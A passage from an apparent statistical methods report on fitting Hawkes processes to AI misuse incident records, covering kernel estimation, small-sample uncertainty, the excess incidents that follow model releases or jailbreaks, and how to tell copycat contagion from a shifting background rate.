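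Scores from a small record are noisy. Suppose the held-out period has 10 incidents and two models expect the same total, but one gives a 10 percent higher intensity at the time of every incident. Its score is higher by 10 × log 1.1 = 0.95. If it had instead given half the other model's intensity for one of those incidents, its advantage would have shrunk to 0.16. The analyst should use several held-out periods and check how much the score differences vary. Brisley did this when comparing models of violent incidents in a psychiatric hospital, dividing the test period into four equal parts. If two settings score about the same, the one with fewer steps and a smoother background is the safer choice.

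A model can predict incidents well and still divide them incorrectly between background and contagion. A model with a background rate that changes over time and a small g may predict next week's incidents about as well as one with a constant background rate and a large g. If the two score equally well but give very different values of n, the analyst should report both values.

### Other ways to estimate the curve

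EM assigns a probability to every possible parent, so it can't represent an incident that makes further incidents less likely. That could happen if a widely reported fraud leads banks to tighten their checks. Bacry and Muzy (2014), in *Second order statistics characterization of Hawkes processes and non-parametric estimation*, describe a method that can find such negative effects. It starts with c(u), the amount by which the incident rate u days after a typical incident exceeds the long-run average. This excess includes children, more distant descendants and other relatives. For a single series, the direct effect g is the solution of a Wiener-Hopf equation:

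c(u) = g(u) + ∫g(v)c(u − v)dv, for u > 0

The analyst measures c from the pairs of incidents in the record and solves for g. Bacry and Muzy applied the method to orders on a futures exchange and to earthquakes. They argue that EM is poorly suited to large datasets in which the effects last long compared with the gaps between background events. But their method is a poor choice for most misuse records. It assumes a stable average rate, so growth in AI use would make c positive at almost every delay. A small sample can also easily produce negative values of g by chance. Finally, the method uses only average rates and correlations, which Hawkes showed can be the same with and without contagion.

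Bonnet and Sangnier use a reproducing-kernel method, which fits a smooth curve for g and allows it to be negative. ("Kernel" here has a second meaning, a function that determines how smooth the curve is.) They designed it for neurons, which briefly can't fire again after firing but may become more active later. Their solution has roughly as many coefficients as there are events, so it depends heavily on a penalty to prevent overfitting. If g is negative anywhere, the process no longer has a family tree, so the branching ratio n is no longer the average number of offspring per event, and 1/(1 − n) is no longer the average family size. The method is most useful when there are many events and a good reason to expect inhibition.

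Lemonnier and Vayatis write g as a sum of exponentials. Their method also allows negative effects and a background rate that changes over time. The computation stays fast, as it does with a single exponential, and the number of exponentials can be chosen on held-out data. Speed rarely matters with a few hundred misuse incidents, but it would with thousands of abuse reports.

Bayesian methods estimate a range of plausible curves. Zhang and colleagues draw one possible family tree at random using the parent probabilities, then draw a plausible μ and g given that tree, and repeat. The curves form a band that is wide where the data provide little information about g. EM corresponds to averaging over infinitely many trees and keeping only the best μ and g. On simulated data, Zhang and colleagues' method recovered both a steadily falling kernel and one that rose and fell repeatedly. However, they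 used the same data to set the prior for μ, the range of values considered plausible in advance. For any given tree, this halves the variance of μ compared with a nearly flat prior. An analyst with few incidents should replace that prior, because it would make the uncertainty in μ look too small.

*Efficient EM-Variational Inference for Hawkes Process* (2019) applies a smoothness prior to both g and a background rate that varies over time. A varying background suits misuse better than a constant one, but the prior then also affects how much of a burst counts as contagion. Analysts should therefore repeat the fit with tighter and looser priors.

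### Working with daily counts

When a record gives only the day of each incident, a discrete-time model avoids inventing times of day. The expected count on day d is

λ_d = μ_d + g₁y_(d−1) + g₂y_(d−2) + …

where y_(d−1) is yesterday's count and g₁ is the number of incidents that each of yesterday's incidents adds today. Kirchner (2015), in *An estimation procedure for the Hawkes process*, uses the fact that models of this kind can approximate a Hawkes process. EM works in the same way, with counts in place of single incidents.

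This formula leaves out triggering within the same day. With the earlier exponential kernel, which halves about every 1.4 days, about 21 percent of direct offspring would arrive on the same calendar day as their parent. With weekly counts, 72 percent would arrive in the same week, so weekly data are poorly suited to measuring an effect that fades in days. Cheysson's *Estimation of Hawkes Processes from Binned Observations* provides software that estimates the underlying continuous process from counts, using the strength of their fluctuations at different frequencies.

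Brisley's discrete model is probably the most useful example for misuse. It learns smooth curves for both the background and the triggering curve g. In simulations, it recovered similar estimates of g whether the background was constant, rising or seasonal. It also predicted held-out counts better than discrete models with a fixed formula for g on US terrorism incidents and weekly cases of cryptosporidiosis, an intestinal infection. It gives only a single best estimate of each curve, so estimating the uncertainty requires a separate method.

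### What a few dozen incidents can show

*Learning Hawkes Processes from a Handful of Events* (Salehi, Trouleau and colleagues, 2019) warns that triggering patterns learned from short records can be unreliable. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a year contains 40 incidents, n is 0.5, and g has the four heights used earlier (0.19, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01 per day). The table compares the expected number of direct offspring at each delay with the number of incident pairs that would have that delay by chance if 40 unrelated incidents were spread over the year.

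| Delay | Direct offspring | Chance pairs | Typical variation in chance pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 7.6 | 4.4 | ±2.1 |
| Days 1 to 3 | 6.4 | 8.8 | ±3.0 |
| Days 3 to 7 | 3.2 | 17.5 | ±4.2 |
| Days 7 to 14 | 2.8 | 30.7 | ±5.5 |

The effect would probably be visible on the first day and borderline on the next two. After that, the offspring can't be distinguished from the noise. The record therefore couldn't show whether g reaches zero after three days or continues at a low level for two weeks, or whether it has a small second peak. An extreme shape would be detectable. If all 20 offspring arrived between days 7 and 14, they would clearly exceed the variation of 5.5.

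The total effect is also uncertain. In this example, the standard error of n is roughly 0.2, so an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.9. The average family could therefore have anywhere from about 1.1 to 10 members. A changing background or inaccurate dates would increase the uncertainty.

More incidents in the same year wouldn't help much with the later delays. Twice as many incidents would produce twice as many offspring but four times as many chance pairs, so the noise would double too. A record twice as long at the same rate would double both offspring and chance pairs, and the noise would grow by only about 40 percent. Pooling different harms to get a larger count therefore wouldn't help much with these delays either. Fitting one shared g to several separate series, such as the same scam in different countries, works more like lengthening the record, provided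 the series don't influence one another and have similar kernels.

Even the 296 deepfake incidents that Abraham and colleagues collected over eight years would be too few to determine the shape of the tail. With the same g, about 21 offspring would arrive between 7 and 14 days after their parent incidents, but about 204 pairs of incidents would fall that far apart by chance, and that number typically varies by 14.

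With so few incidents, two or three steps are usually enough, and penalties or priors become essential. Salehi and colleagues developed a Bayesian version of EM that learns a separate penalty for each parameter. In their tests on short records, it beat methods that use a single shared penalty. But they measured how well it predicted events and found links between series, which are both easier than recovering the exact shape of a curve. Splitting the data into types of misuse makes the problem harder, because five types that can each trigger themselves and one another require 25 kernels.

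### Bootstrap intervals

In small samples, Hawkes process estimates are often very skewed, but the usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that estimates follow a symmetrical bell curve around the true value. In simulations with exponential kernels, Cavaliere, Lu and colleagues (2021) found in *Bootstrap Inference for Hawkes and General Point Processes* that the standard intervals can contain the true value much less often than they should. Bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting the model to simulated data, corrected this.

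For a parametric bootstrap, the analyst treats the fitted μ and g as true and simulates perhaps 1,000 new records of the same length. Lima describes a convenient way to build each record's family tree one generation at a time, starting from background incidents drawn at the rate μ(t). The computer discards any incident that falls after the end of the record. The simulated dates should be as imprecise as the real ones, for example rounded to the day. The analyst then fits each simulated record the same way as the original, including the choice of steps and bandwidth. The middle 95 percent of the 1,000 values of n gives an interval for n, and the same procedure works for μ and each height of g.

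Cavaliere and colleagues also propose a faster version, which keeps the fitted intensity from the original record fixed and draws new incidents from it. This version did particularly well in their simulations. They applied bootstrap methods to Danish tweets before and after a political announcement about COVID-19 and detected changes in both the average rate and the speed of decay that standard methods might have missed. Like a model release, an announcement has a known date, but tweets are much more plentiful than recorded misuse incidents.

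A bootstrap measures only the uncertainty that would exist if the fitted model were correct. If a heavy penalty has flattened the peak in g, every simulated record will come from the flattened curve, and the interval may miss the true peak. Likewise, if the fitted background is too smooth to follow an outside surge, its interval may miss the surge. This is one reason to check the fit separately.

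Intervals are also unreliable when the estimate of n is zero, as in the three-incident example, because the simulated records then contain no contagion. The analyst can instead simulate records with n set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and find the largest value that still produces an estimate of zero reasonably often. With only three incidents, that value would be high, because families with few or no children are common even when n is large.

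## Measuring the excess after a release or jailbreak

With only μ and g in the model, every incident belongs either to the background or to an earlier incident. To measure the effect of a release, the analyst adds the release term to the intensity:

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ s(t − rₖ) + Σ g(t − tᵢ)

Each rₖ is the date of one release or jailbreak in the calendar, and the first sum covers those before time t. The second sum covers earlier incidents, as before. The area under s is A, the average number of incidents that a release causes directly. In the family tree, a release is a parent that doesn't count as an incident. A can be any size, but n must still be below 1 for the families to die out. *Population viewpoint on Hawkes processes* (Boumezoued, 2015) studies a general version of this model, in which outside events and earlier incidents both raise the intensity.

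The EM algorithm changes only by adding releases as candidate parents. In step 2, the probability that a release directly caused incident i is s(tᵢ − rₖ)/λ(tᵢ). In step 3, the new height of s on each of its steps is the sum of these probabilities for the incidents in that step, divided by the product of the step's width and the number of releases. With a single release, there are no other releases to average over, so narrow steps would fit every chance cluster in the weeks after it. Using two or three wide steps or an exponential curve is safer, as is fitting one shared shape to several releases.

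Even an exponential release term is hard to estimate precisely. In *Modeling FX market activity around macroeconomic news*, Rambaldi, Pennesi and Lillo (2014) fitted one to changes in currency quotes around 266 economic announcements. The euro-dollar quote changed 17,579 times on average in the three-hour window around an announcement, yet the typical uncertainty in both the height and the decay rate was about 50 percent. The area under the term differed clearly between announcements with large and small effects on trading, while the height and the decay rate taken separately did not. An analyst with a few dozen misuse incidents can likewise expect to learn more about A than about the exact shape of s.

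### From direct incidents to the total excess

Let x(t) be the excess rate, the expected number of additional incidents per day t days after the release. Some of them come directly from the release, and earlier additional incidents trigger the rest:

x(t) = s(t) + ∫g(v)x(t − v)dv, with the integral running from 0 to t

The background incidents and their descendants are the same with and without the release, so they cancel out. Adding up x(t) over all days turns s into A and the integral into n times the total excess, X:

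X = A + nX, which gives X = A/(1 − n)

Rambaldi, Filimonov and Lillo (2016), in *Detection of intensity bursts using Hawkes processes*, use the same formula for bursts of currency trading.

Suppose a release directly causes 30 incidents, n is 0.4, and both s and g decay exponentially at 0.25 per day. Then s(u) = 7.5e^(−0.25u) and g(u) = 0.1e^(−0.25u), and the solution is

x(t) = 7.5e^(−0.15t)

The total excess is 30/0.6 = 50 incidents, of which 30 are direct and 20 are triggered. About 43.9 of the 50 fall within 14 days. Fewer than one of the 6.1 that come later is direct.

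The kernel halves every 2.8 days, but the excess halves every 4.6 days because new incidents partly replace the fading influence of old ones. When s and g share a decay rate δ, the excess decays at δ(1 − n). A formula in Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, implies the same rate. With the same kernel shape and n = 0.9, the excess would halve only every 28 days. If s and g decay at different rates, the excess eventually decays at the slower of the release term's own rate and δ(1 − n). Interest in a jailbreak might halve every day, but the excess would still eventually halve only every 4.6 days if copycats behaved as in this example. A published "decay time" is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst states which curve it describes.

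The formula gives the average for a release of this kind. To estimate how many recorded incidents descend from a particular release, the analyst can trace the parent probabilities back through the record. Suppose an incident happens when the intensity is 5 per day, of which the background contributes 2, the release term 2.5 and one earlier incident 0.5. The new incident's parent is then the release with probability 0.5 and the earlier incident with probability 0.1. If the earlier incident has a 60 percent chance of descending from the release, the new one has a chance of 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.56, or 56 percent. Adding up these chances over all incidents gives the estimated number of descendants.

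### The same excess with a different split

If n is 0.7 and the total is still 50, the release causes only 15 incidents directly, and earlier incidents trigger the other 35. If s and g both decay at 0.5 per day instead of 0.25, the excess rate is again exactly 7.5e^(−0.15t). A model with no contagion also produces this curve if its release term decays at 0.15 per day and causes all 50 incidents directly.

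| | n = 0 | n = 0.4 | n = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct incidents | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Triggered incidents | 0 | 20 | 35 |
| Days for s to halve | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Days for the excess to halve | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 7 | 12 | 24 |

The expected number of additional incidents is the same on every day in all three columns, so an estimate of the total can be accurate even when the estimated split is badly wrong. The columns differ in how much the total would vary if the same release could happen many times. The variance of the total is A/(1 − n)³, which is higher when the incidents come from a few large families. But each release happens only once, and whether n can be estimated from the data at all is a separate problem.

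*Hierarchical excitatory processes for modelling event-time data* (2026) develops a model without contagion, for neurons that fire more often after an outside stimulus and then return to normal. An analyst who needs only the total could use such a model without estimating n. The split between copied incidents and the rest matters for choosing a response, because preventing all copying would avert 20 incidents in the second column and 35 in the third, but none in the first.

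The total is this robust only if A and n come from the same fit. Within a single fit, an overestimate of n tends to go with an underestimate of A, because together they have to match the number of recorded incidents. An analyst who took A = 30 from one study and n = 0.7 from another would get 30/0.3 = 100 incidents, twice the right answer.

Small effects can't be detected in any case. If the normal rate is 2 incidents per day, a two-week period contains 28 on average, and that count varies by at least 5 by chance, so an excess of 44 would stand out clearly but an excess of 5 would not.

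### What happens when the release is left out

If the model has no release term, a burst after the release often inflates the estimate of n. In the 2016 simulations by Rambaldi and colleagues, a plain Hawkes model fitted to a record containing one outside burst gave estimates of n up to about 1, even when the true value was 0.3. Adding a term for the burst recovered the correct value.

The 2014 study by Rambaldi and colleagues found the same pattern in real trading data. For announcements with a large effect, including the news in the model lowered n. Without the news, the model predicted too much activity before these announcements and too little afterward, because a higher n raises the expected rate throughout the record instead of only after the event. An analyst who leaves a major jailbreak out of the model could therefore overestimate ordinary contagion and still underestimate the burst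 after the jailbreak.

Adding a term for a burst that never happened is a smaller risk in large samples. In simulated records with no burst and at least 1,000 events, the 2016 procedure wrongly added one in at most 1.3 percent of cases. It missed real bursts much more often when contagion was strong. With about 5,000 events per record, it found a short burst of 50 direct events in 76 percent of cases at n = 0.3 but in only 9 percent at n = 0.9, where ordinary families can be just as large. The procedure also had to find the date of the burst, which is harder than testing a known release date.

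### Cyberattacks and published vulnerabilities

Boumezoued and colleagues applied a model with outside events to cyberattacks, which are probably the closest published parallel to AI misuse. Their outside events are software vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit once they become public, much as people can use a jailbreak once it circulates. In one simulated record with 40 outside events a day, the full model gave an estimate of 0.69 for n, whose true value was 0.71. Leaving out the outside events raised that estimate to 1.04 and gave an estimated background of 49 per day, when the true value was 5.

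They then fitted the model to 2,528 attacks from 2021, taken from Hackmageddon, a public timeline of reported cyberattacks. They fitted it first without any vulnerabilities, then with three increasingly long lists of them.

| Vulnerabilities included | Entries in 2021 | n | Implied long-run attacks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.61 | 6.93 |
| Those named in Hackmageddon's attack records | 128 | 0.58 | 6.90 |
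| Those on a US government list of exploited flaws | 175 | 0.56 | 6.98 |
| Those in the US National Vulnerability Database with a severity score above 5 | 17,829 | 0.36 | 6.96 |

Boumezoued and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent contagion was a response to new vulnerabilities. The direction of the change fits the simulations, but the size of the final drop is open to doubt. The stable long-run rate is weak support, because almost any model that fits the record will reproduce its average of 6.93 attacks per day (2,528 in 365 days). As in the worked example, the total can stay the same while the split between causes changes.

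The longest list has about 49 entries a day. According to the fit, one entry in 24 directly leads to an attack, and the effect halves in about nine hours. With so many small, brief effects, the list may act mainly as a flexible background rate. If the entries arrived randomly at a steady rate, they would add about 2.0 attacks per day, give or take 0.3, which is too steady to explain much of what the model would otherwise attribute to contagion. The fall in n therefore probably comes from larger swings in the list, such as quiet weekends and days when the database publishes a large batch. If reports of attacks also drop on weekends, the list would help predict them without causing any. Refitting the model with the list shifted by exactly four weeks, as a kind of placebo test, could reveal this because the shift preserves the weekly rhythm.

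The likelihoods may not settle the question either. They improve with each longer list, but the formula that Boumezoued and colleagues give also includes the probability of the vulnerability dates. If the published values include that probability, each is calculated on different data, and the analyst can't use them to rank the models. A test of how well each model fits the timing of the attacks gave p-values of 0.048, 0.051 and 0.17 for the three lists, where a low value indicates a poor fit. The model with the longest list fit best, but a flexible background would also have improved the fit.

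The fitted model also gives every vulnerability on a list the same effect. Yet Hackmageddon links 30 attacks to a single flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, while most entries in the national database lead to none. *Hawkes processes in finance*, a 2015 review, notes that the fitted effect of economic news also differed widely between announcements. The 2014 study by Rambaldi and colleagues suggests letting the height of the effect depend on how surprising the news was, or giving each event its own term when there are only a few. For AI misuse, the severity ratings in the calendar could replace surprise. A short calendar of releases that could plausibly matter is also less likely to act as a second background rate than a list of every model update.

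### Pulses that fade and steps that last

The formula A/(1 − n) assumes that the direct effect of a release eventually fades. A model with open weights might instead raise misuse permanently. If it adds h direct incidents per day indefinitely, the excess rate climbs from h to h/(1 − n) and stays there. The total then has no limit, so the analyst can only report the excess over a stated period, such as the first 90 days.

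A model that allows only a fading pulse after a release can badly misdescribe a permanent increase in the rate. Suppose a release permanently raises the rate from 2 to 4 incidents per day, with no contagion. If the background is constant and the record includes a long period before the release, an exponential release term will become almost flat. Its estimated decay time will keep growing as the record gets longer, which is a useful warning sign. If the analyst makes s end after 14 days, the pulse can account for only the first 28 extra incidents. A higher background or more contagion then has to account for the later ones.

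A background estimate that varies over time can hide the mistake. Suppose a release raises the rate from 2 incidents per day to 4 for at least a year, adding 730 incidents in the first year. The analyst estimates the background by smoothing all the incidents with a bell-shaped curve that has a standard deviation of 30 days, then attributes whatever is left after the release to a pulse. The smoothed rate is already 3 per day on the release date, because it averages the periods before and after, and it approaches 4 over the next two months. The remaining gap starts at 1 incident per day, halves in 20 days and adds up to about 24 incidents, so the analyst would report a modest, temporary excess.

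The remedy is to fit a pulse and a step together and to estimate the background from exposure or from the period before the release. The data that distinguish the pulse from the step come late. In the worked example, the pulse would produce fewer than one additional incident between days 30 and 60, while a step of 2 per day would produce 60. When the record is sparse, the difference can take many months to appear.

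Deepfakes show how uncertain the choice can be. In Abraham and colleagues' adjusted series, incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for 43 months, until the data ended in September 2025. The raw average went from about 0.3 incidents a month in the period before the rise to 6.5 afterward. They describe this as a lasting change and link it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both tools seem to have appeared only in 2023, more than a year after the rise began. If so, the tools can't have caused it, although they may have contributed to the surge in raw counts that year.

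The date and shape of the change also depend on the analysis settings. Abraham and colleagues searched for shifts in level with a method that penalizes each additional shift. With a lower penalty, the series is near its average until June 2020, well below it until September 2021 and near it again until December 2022. It then rises above average in January 2023 and falls back in February 2025, which looks more like a two-year pulse than a permanent step. They prefer the version with fewer shifts because it appears across a wider range of penalties. But the main shift moved to February 2022 or September 2021 when they changed how quickly old interest in a tool loses weight in their measure of exposure.

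That measure of exposure includes the popularity of Roop and FaceFusion, so it removes part of any effect these tools had by attracting new users. It also complicates the apparent decline in risk in 2025, when raw incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really fell or the exposure measure grew faster than the incidents. To estimate the excess caused by one of these tools, an analyst would need a measure of exposure that excludes that tool.

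### Patches and withdrawals

The effect of a release can also end abruptly. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on June 12, three days after its launch, so the release term should stop or drop sharply on that date. Boumezoued and colleagues include a similar change in their model, with a second phase that begins when organizations respond to an outbreak. In this phase, new vulnerabilities stop adding attacks, and the background rate and the influence of past attacks can shrink too. They used the second phase only for scenarios and didn't estimate it from data, because response times vary so much between organizations.

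In the worked example, suppose a patch on day 5 ends all direct misuse. Without it, 8.6 more direct incidents would have followed, or 14.3 incidents including the copycats they led to. The patch reduces the excess from 50 to 35.7. Earlier incidents can still inspire copycats, so the excess rate falls from 3.5 to 1.4 per day rather than to zero, and then halves every 4.6 days as before. An analyst who ignored the patch would mistake this sudden drop for a naturally short effect and underestimate how many incidents a similar jailbreak could cause if nobody fixed it.

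### Releases that come close together

When releases come weeks apart, the effects of one may still be fading when the next begins. The 2016 simulations by Rambaldi and colleagues included records with two bursts, about 10,000 events and n = 0.7. When a small burst followed soon after a large one, the procedure found the small one only half the time. When the gap was four times as long, it found the small burst in 90 percent of cases. Estimates of the small burst's decay time were especially uncertain, with errors that could exceed 60 percent. Knowing the release dates would make the bursts easier to find but wouldn't remove the overlap.

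Suppose the normal rate is 2 incidents per day and a second release comes a week after the first. If the first release adds 7.5e^(−0.15t) incidents per day, as in the worked example, the first week should contain about 47 incidents. If the excess decays at 0.05 per day instead, the week should contain about 58. Such counts vary by about 7 through chance, so one week of data can't reliably distinguish the two decay rates. But after the second release, the first would still cause 17 more incidents with the faster decay and 106 with the slower. The estimated effect of the second release depends heavily on which number the analyst subtracts. Later data could help, because the slower decay still leaves 1.7 extra incidents a day after a month, but there may have been a third release by then.

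One solution is to use only isolated events. Rambaldi and colleagues did this in their 2014 study, keeping 266 of 723 announcements, but few AI releases are likely to be isolated for long enough. A more practical approach is to estimate a separate height for each release and assume they all share a decay time. If the separate effects remain too uncertain, the analyst can report one excess for the whole group, which can usually be estimated much more precisely.

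Adding the effects together assumes that one release doesn't change the effect of another. If people who misuse one AI model switch to a better one, the second release may cause few additional incidents while ending the effect of the first. A Hawkes model that can only add effects would show a slower decay for the first release and little or no effect for the second.

### Releases timed in response to events

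The release term treats the dates in the calendar as independent of misuse. That is reasonable for economic announcements scheduled long in advance, but a jailbreak may enter an AI calendar because a burst of incidents made it famous. If the analyst uses the date of the news coverage, the release term will start near the peak of the burst. It will then miss the incidents before the peak and may count the natural decline of an ordinary cluster as the fading effect of the jailbreak. Using the date when the method began to circulate avoids this problem.

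Misuse can also come before the event that seems to explain it. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) collected 231 political deepfakes from May to December 2024 and compared their dates with 21 events in the US presidential campaign. Nearly two thirds appeared on six days between August 14 and 20, with a peak of 50 on August 18. The Democratic convention opened on August 19, although the study's list gives August 21. A release term starting on either date would miss most of the spike.

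Anticipation of the convention could explain the spike, but so could the image generator that xAI added to Grok on August 13, the day before the spike began. That release isn't among the 21 campaign events. The two explanations would lead to very different estimates of the effect of a convention or an image generator on the number of deepfakes, and a single week of data can't separate them.

The analyst can test for early effects by adding a term that rises in the days before the event. Rambaldi and colleagues did this for economic news in a 2014 study. The early effect was often small or absent. Where traders prepared for an announcement, the term greatly improved the fit and left the estimated effect afterward almost unchanged. For a model release, a rise beforehand might come from early access or a leak. Misuse might also have already been growing for other reasons, in which case part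 of the later excess would have happened anyway.

Companies' responses are even more closely tied to misuse. Abraham and colleagues compared their adjusted deepfake series in the three months before and after each of 22 policy events. The series fell sharply after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020 and rose sharply after Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge in December 2019. Both changes were statistically significant, but the database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month at the time, so each three-month window contained less than one incident on average. The policies may also have been responses to growing concern, which makes it hard to separate their effects from the trend that prompted them.

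The analyst must also decide which later events to treat as consequences of the release. For example, X restricted Grok's image editing on January 8 because of the misuse that followed Musk's posts. If the scenario without the posts still includes the restriction, misuse falls on January 8 in both scenarios. If it omits the restriction, because X might never have acted without the posts, misuse continues in that scenario and the excess attributed to the posts is smaller.

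## Telling contagion from many people reacting to the same event

If misuse doubles in the month after a jailbreak, twice as many people may be trying it independently, or each incident may be inspiring more imitators. We can't tell which from the number of incidents per day, because a higher background rate μ(t) and a higher branching ratio n can produce the same intensity. But the spacing of incidents differs, because only imitators' timing depends on earlier incidents, with delays that follow the triggering kernel g.

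### What the spacing can show

Two hypothetical records each contain 60 incidents in 30 days. In the first, all the incidents are independent. In the second, n is 0.5 and the kernel halves every 1.4 days, as in earlier examples. The first record would contain about 116 pairs of incidents less than a day apart, and the second about 130. But the first number varies by about 11 in either direction by chance, so a single month gives at most weak evidence of contagion. Ten months at the same rate would produce about 190 extra pairs, against a chance variation of about 35, which would be strong evidence if the background rate stayed constant.

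A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it. A completely flexible background can explain any record without contagion, so whether n is identifiable depends on whether the background changes on a different time scale from copying. An analyst can tell copying within two days from a background that drifts over several months. It is much harder to tell copying from a crowd that a jailbreak attracts for three days, because the crowd's incidents are about as close together as copycat incidents would be.

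### Clusters with a common cause

The usual model of many people reacting to the same event is the Neyman-Scott process. Unrecorded events, such as posts in a private forum, happen at random, and each one sets off a random number of incidents after independent delays. None of these incidents leads to another. A release in the calendar works the same way, but its date is known, so the release term can represent it.

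Neyman-Scott clusters and Hawkes families can produce pairs of incidents equally often at every time gap. In the contagion example above, the rate just after a typical incident is 0.375 per day higher than average, and this excess halves every 2.8 days. Suppose instead that there is no contagion, but two hidden events happen every three days on average. Each sets off an average of three incidents, after exponentially distributed delays with a median of 2.8 days. The average rate is again 2 incidents per day, and the excess after a typical incident is the same at every delay. An analyst who looked only at pairs could not tell the two cases apart with any amount of data, as Hawkes's comparison of the two kinds of process implies.

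The two models do differ in larger groups of incidents. With contagion, about 30 percent of the incidents in this example are background incidents that nobody copied. In the Neyman-Scott version, only 5 percent of incidents are the only one their hidden event caused. A method based on the full likelihood can use this difference, but at two incidents per day the clusters overlap so much that it is hard to tell which incidents stand alone.

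McGovern (2024) warns in *Causality in Point Processes* that a triggering model would indicate contagion even in Los Angeles parking tickets, which cluster because parking is scarce at certain times and places. He developed a test that compares the likelihoods of a Hawkes model, which represents contagion, and a Neyman-Scott model, which represents a shared cause, then checks the result against simulated records. Applied to weekly case counts, the test correctly separated measles and chlamydia, which are contagious, from Lyme disease, whose cases cluster because people catch it from ticks. He found no evidence of clustering in adolescent suicides in the United States from 2018 to 2021.

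The disease results are encouraging because misuse analysts often have only weekly counts. But three diseases are a small sample, and health departments record far more cases of chlamydia than there are incidents in any AI misuse database.

### How a moving background imitates contagion

A change in the background rate can look like contagion even if the background doesn't form clusters. Suppose incidents are independent but average one a day for a year and then three a day for the next year, because more people use AI. An analyst fits a model that assumes a constant background and lets each incident affect the rate for the next 14 days. The previous 14 days contain about 14 incidents in the first year and about 42 in the second, so past incidents predict the current rate very well. A least-squares fit would put n at about 0.88, although its true value is zero. With a maximum delay of 30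 days, the estimate would rise to 0.94, because a longer history predicts the rate even better.

Filimonov and Sornette found the same effect with realistic changes in activity in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They simulated independent events at each trading day's observed rate of price changes in a US stock-index future, so the true n was zero. Fits to two-month windows from 1998 to 2012 gave estimates close to 1 for almost the whole period. The estimates stayed above 0.8 when they left out unusually short trading days.

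Other simulated records joined two halves that both contained contagion. When n was 0.5 in both halves but the background rate differed by 40 percent, the estimate of n was 0.9. A 60 percent difference raised it to 1. When the background rates were equal but n was 0.5 in one half and 0.3 in the other, the estimate was 0.8, higher than either true value. The records were very long, so the bias doesn't come from a lack of data. AI use could easily change by 40 percent within a year.

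Even without a trend, irregular background arrivals can bias the estimate of n. Wheatley, Filimonov and Sornette (2014), in *Estimation of the Hawkes Process With Renewal Immigration Using the EM Algorithm*, simulated background events that came in bunches separated by long gaps, with a true n of 0.5. A standard Hawkes model overestimated n by 0.17 in the median case with an exponential kernel and by 0.31 with a power-law kernel. The power law's long tail probably makes it easier to fit bunches of background events as triggered ones.

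In another simulation, Wheatley and colleagues let the background rise and fall once in a smooth wave, peaking at five times its lowest level. Assuming a constant background raised the estimate of n by more than 0.6 when the true value was 0.1, but by only about 0.1 when the true value was 0.5. The error is largest when there is little contagion because, with more contagion, the many short delays between parents and offspring keep the fitted kernel too short to also follow the wave.

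Letting the background rate vary removed this bias, but this was unusually easy because the wave lasted 2,500 times as long as the average delay between parent and offspring. If copycat incidents came two days after the original on average, a wave with the same ratio would last almost 14 years.

Another way to limit the problem is to fit the model to short periods in which the background hardly changes. Lallouache and Challet (2014), in *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data*, did this with euro-dollar trades. Their best models passed three statistical tests when fitted to single hours and did fairly well on single days, but failed on longer periods because market behavior kept changing. An active hour contained about 1,500 trades on average. Collecting that many misuse incidents would take more than 40 years at the rate of three per month in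 Abraham and colleagues' deepfake series, so an analyst of misuse has to model the changing background instead.

### Letting an outside surge compete with contagion

Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, tested whether a fit can tell a burst of contagion from a surge in the background. He measured time in units of the kernel's memory time, which for his exponential kernel is the average delay between an incident and its direct offspring. Each simulated record lasted 40 memory times and had n = 0.65 outside the burst. There were 200 records of each of three kinds:

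- **Runaway contagion:** n rises to 1.35 for eight memory times, then returns to 0.65.
- **Outside surge:** the background becomes five times as high for the same eight memory times, while n stays at 0.65.
- **No episode:** nothing changes.

With an average copying delay of two days, these would be 80-day records with a 16-day burst.

He then fitted four models: one with a constant background and constant n, one in which n changes during one episode, one in which the background changes during one episode, and one in which both change. He used a computer search to find the episode's start and end dates, and chose among the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters. The procedure reports runaway contagion only if the chosen model includes an episode in n and the estimate of n is significantly above 1.

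For comparison, Sornette also used kernel smoothing, which lets both the background and n vary as smooth curves with bandwidths chosen in advance. The table shows how often each method indicated runaway contagion. Bandwidths are given in multiples of the memory time.

| Method | Runaway contagion | No episode | Outside surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only n may have an episode | 78% | 0% | 2.5% |
| All four models compete | 71% | 0% | 0.5% |
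| Smoothing, bandwidth 2 for both | 49% | 13% | 9.5% |
| Smoothing, bandwidth 6 for both | 61% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Smoothing, bandwidth 10 for background and 2 for n | 94% | 17% | 34% |

Allowing for an outside surge as an alternative explanation reduced false alarms from 2.5 to 0.5 percent, or from five records to one. It also reduced detection of real runaway contagion from 78 to 71 percent, because the procedure attributed 12.5 percent of the real episodes to an outside surge. Allowing for a surge is probably still worthwhile for misuse, since a release or jailbreak makes one likely.

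No single bandwidth works for both kinds of burst. In the smoothing results, a background bandwidth of 2 let the estimated background follow the contagion and rise to about six times its true level. A bandwidth of 10 was too wide to follow a sudden outside surge, so the fit attributed the surge to contagion.

The comparison somewhat favors the four-model method. The simulated bursts start and stop abruptly, as its models assume, while real interest in a jailbreak may build up and fade gradually. The smoothing method also had no significance test. It reported runaway contagion whenever the estimated n exceeded 1 at any moment, and a stricter rule would have produced fewer false alarms.

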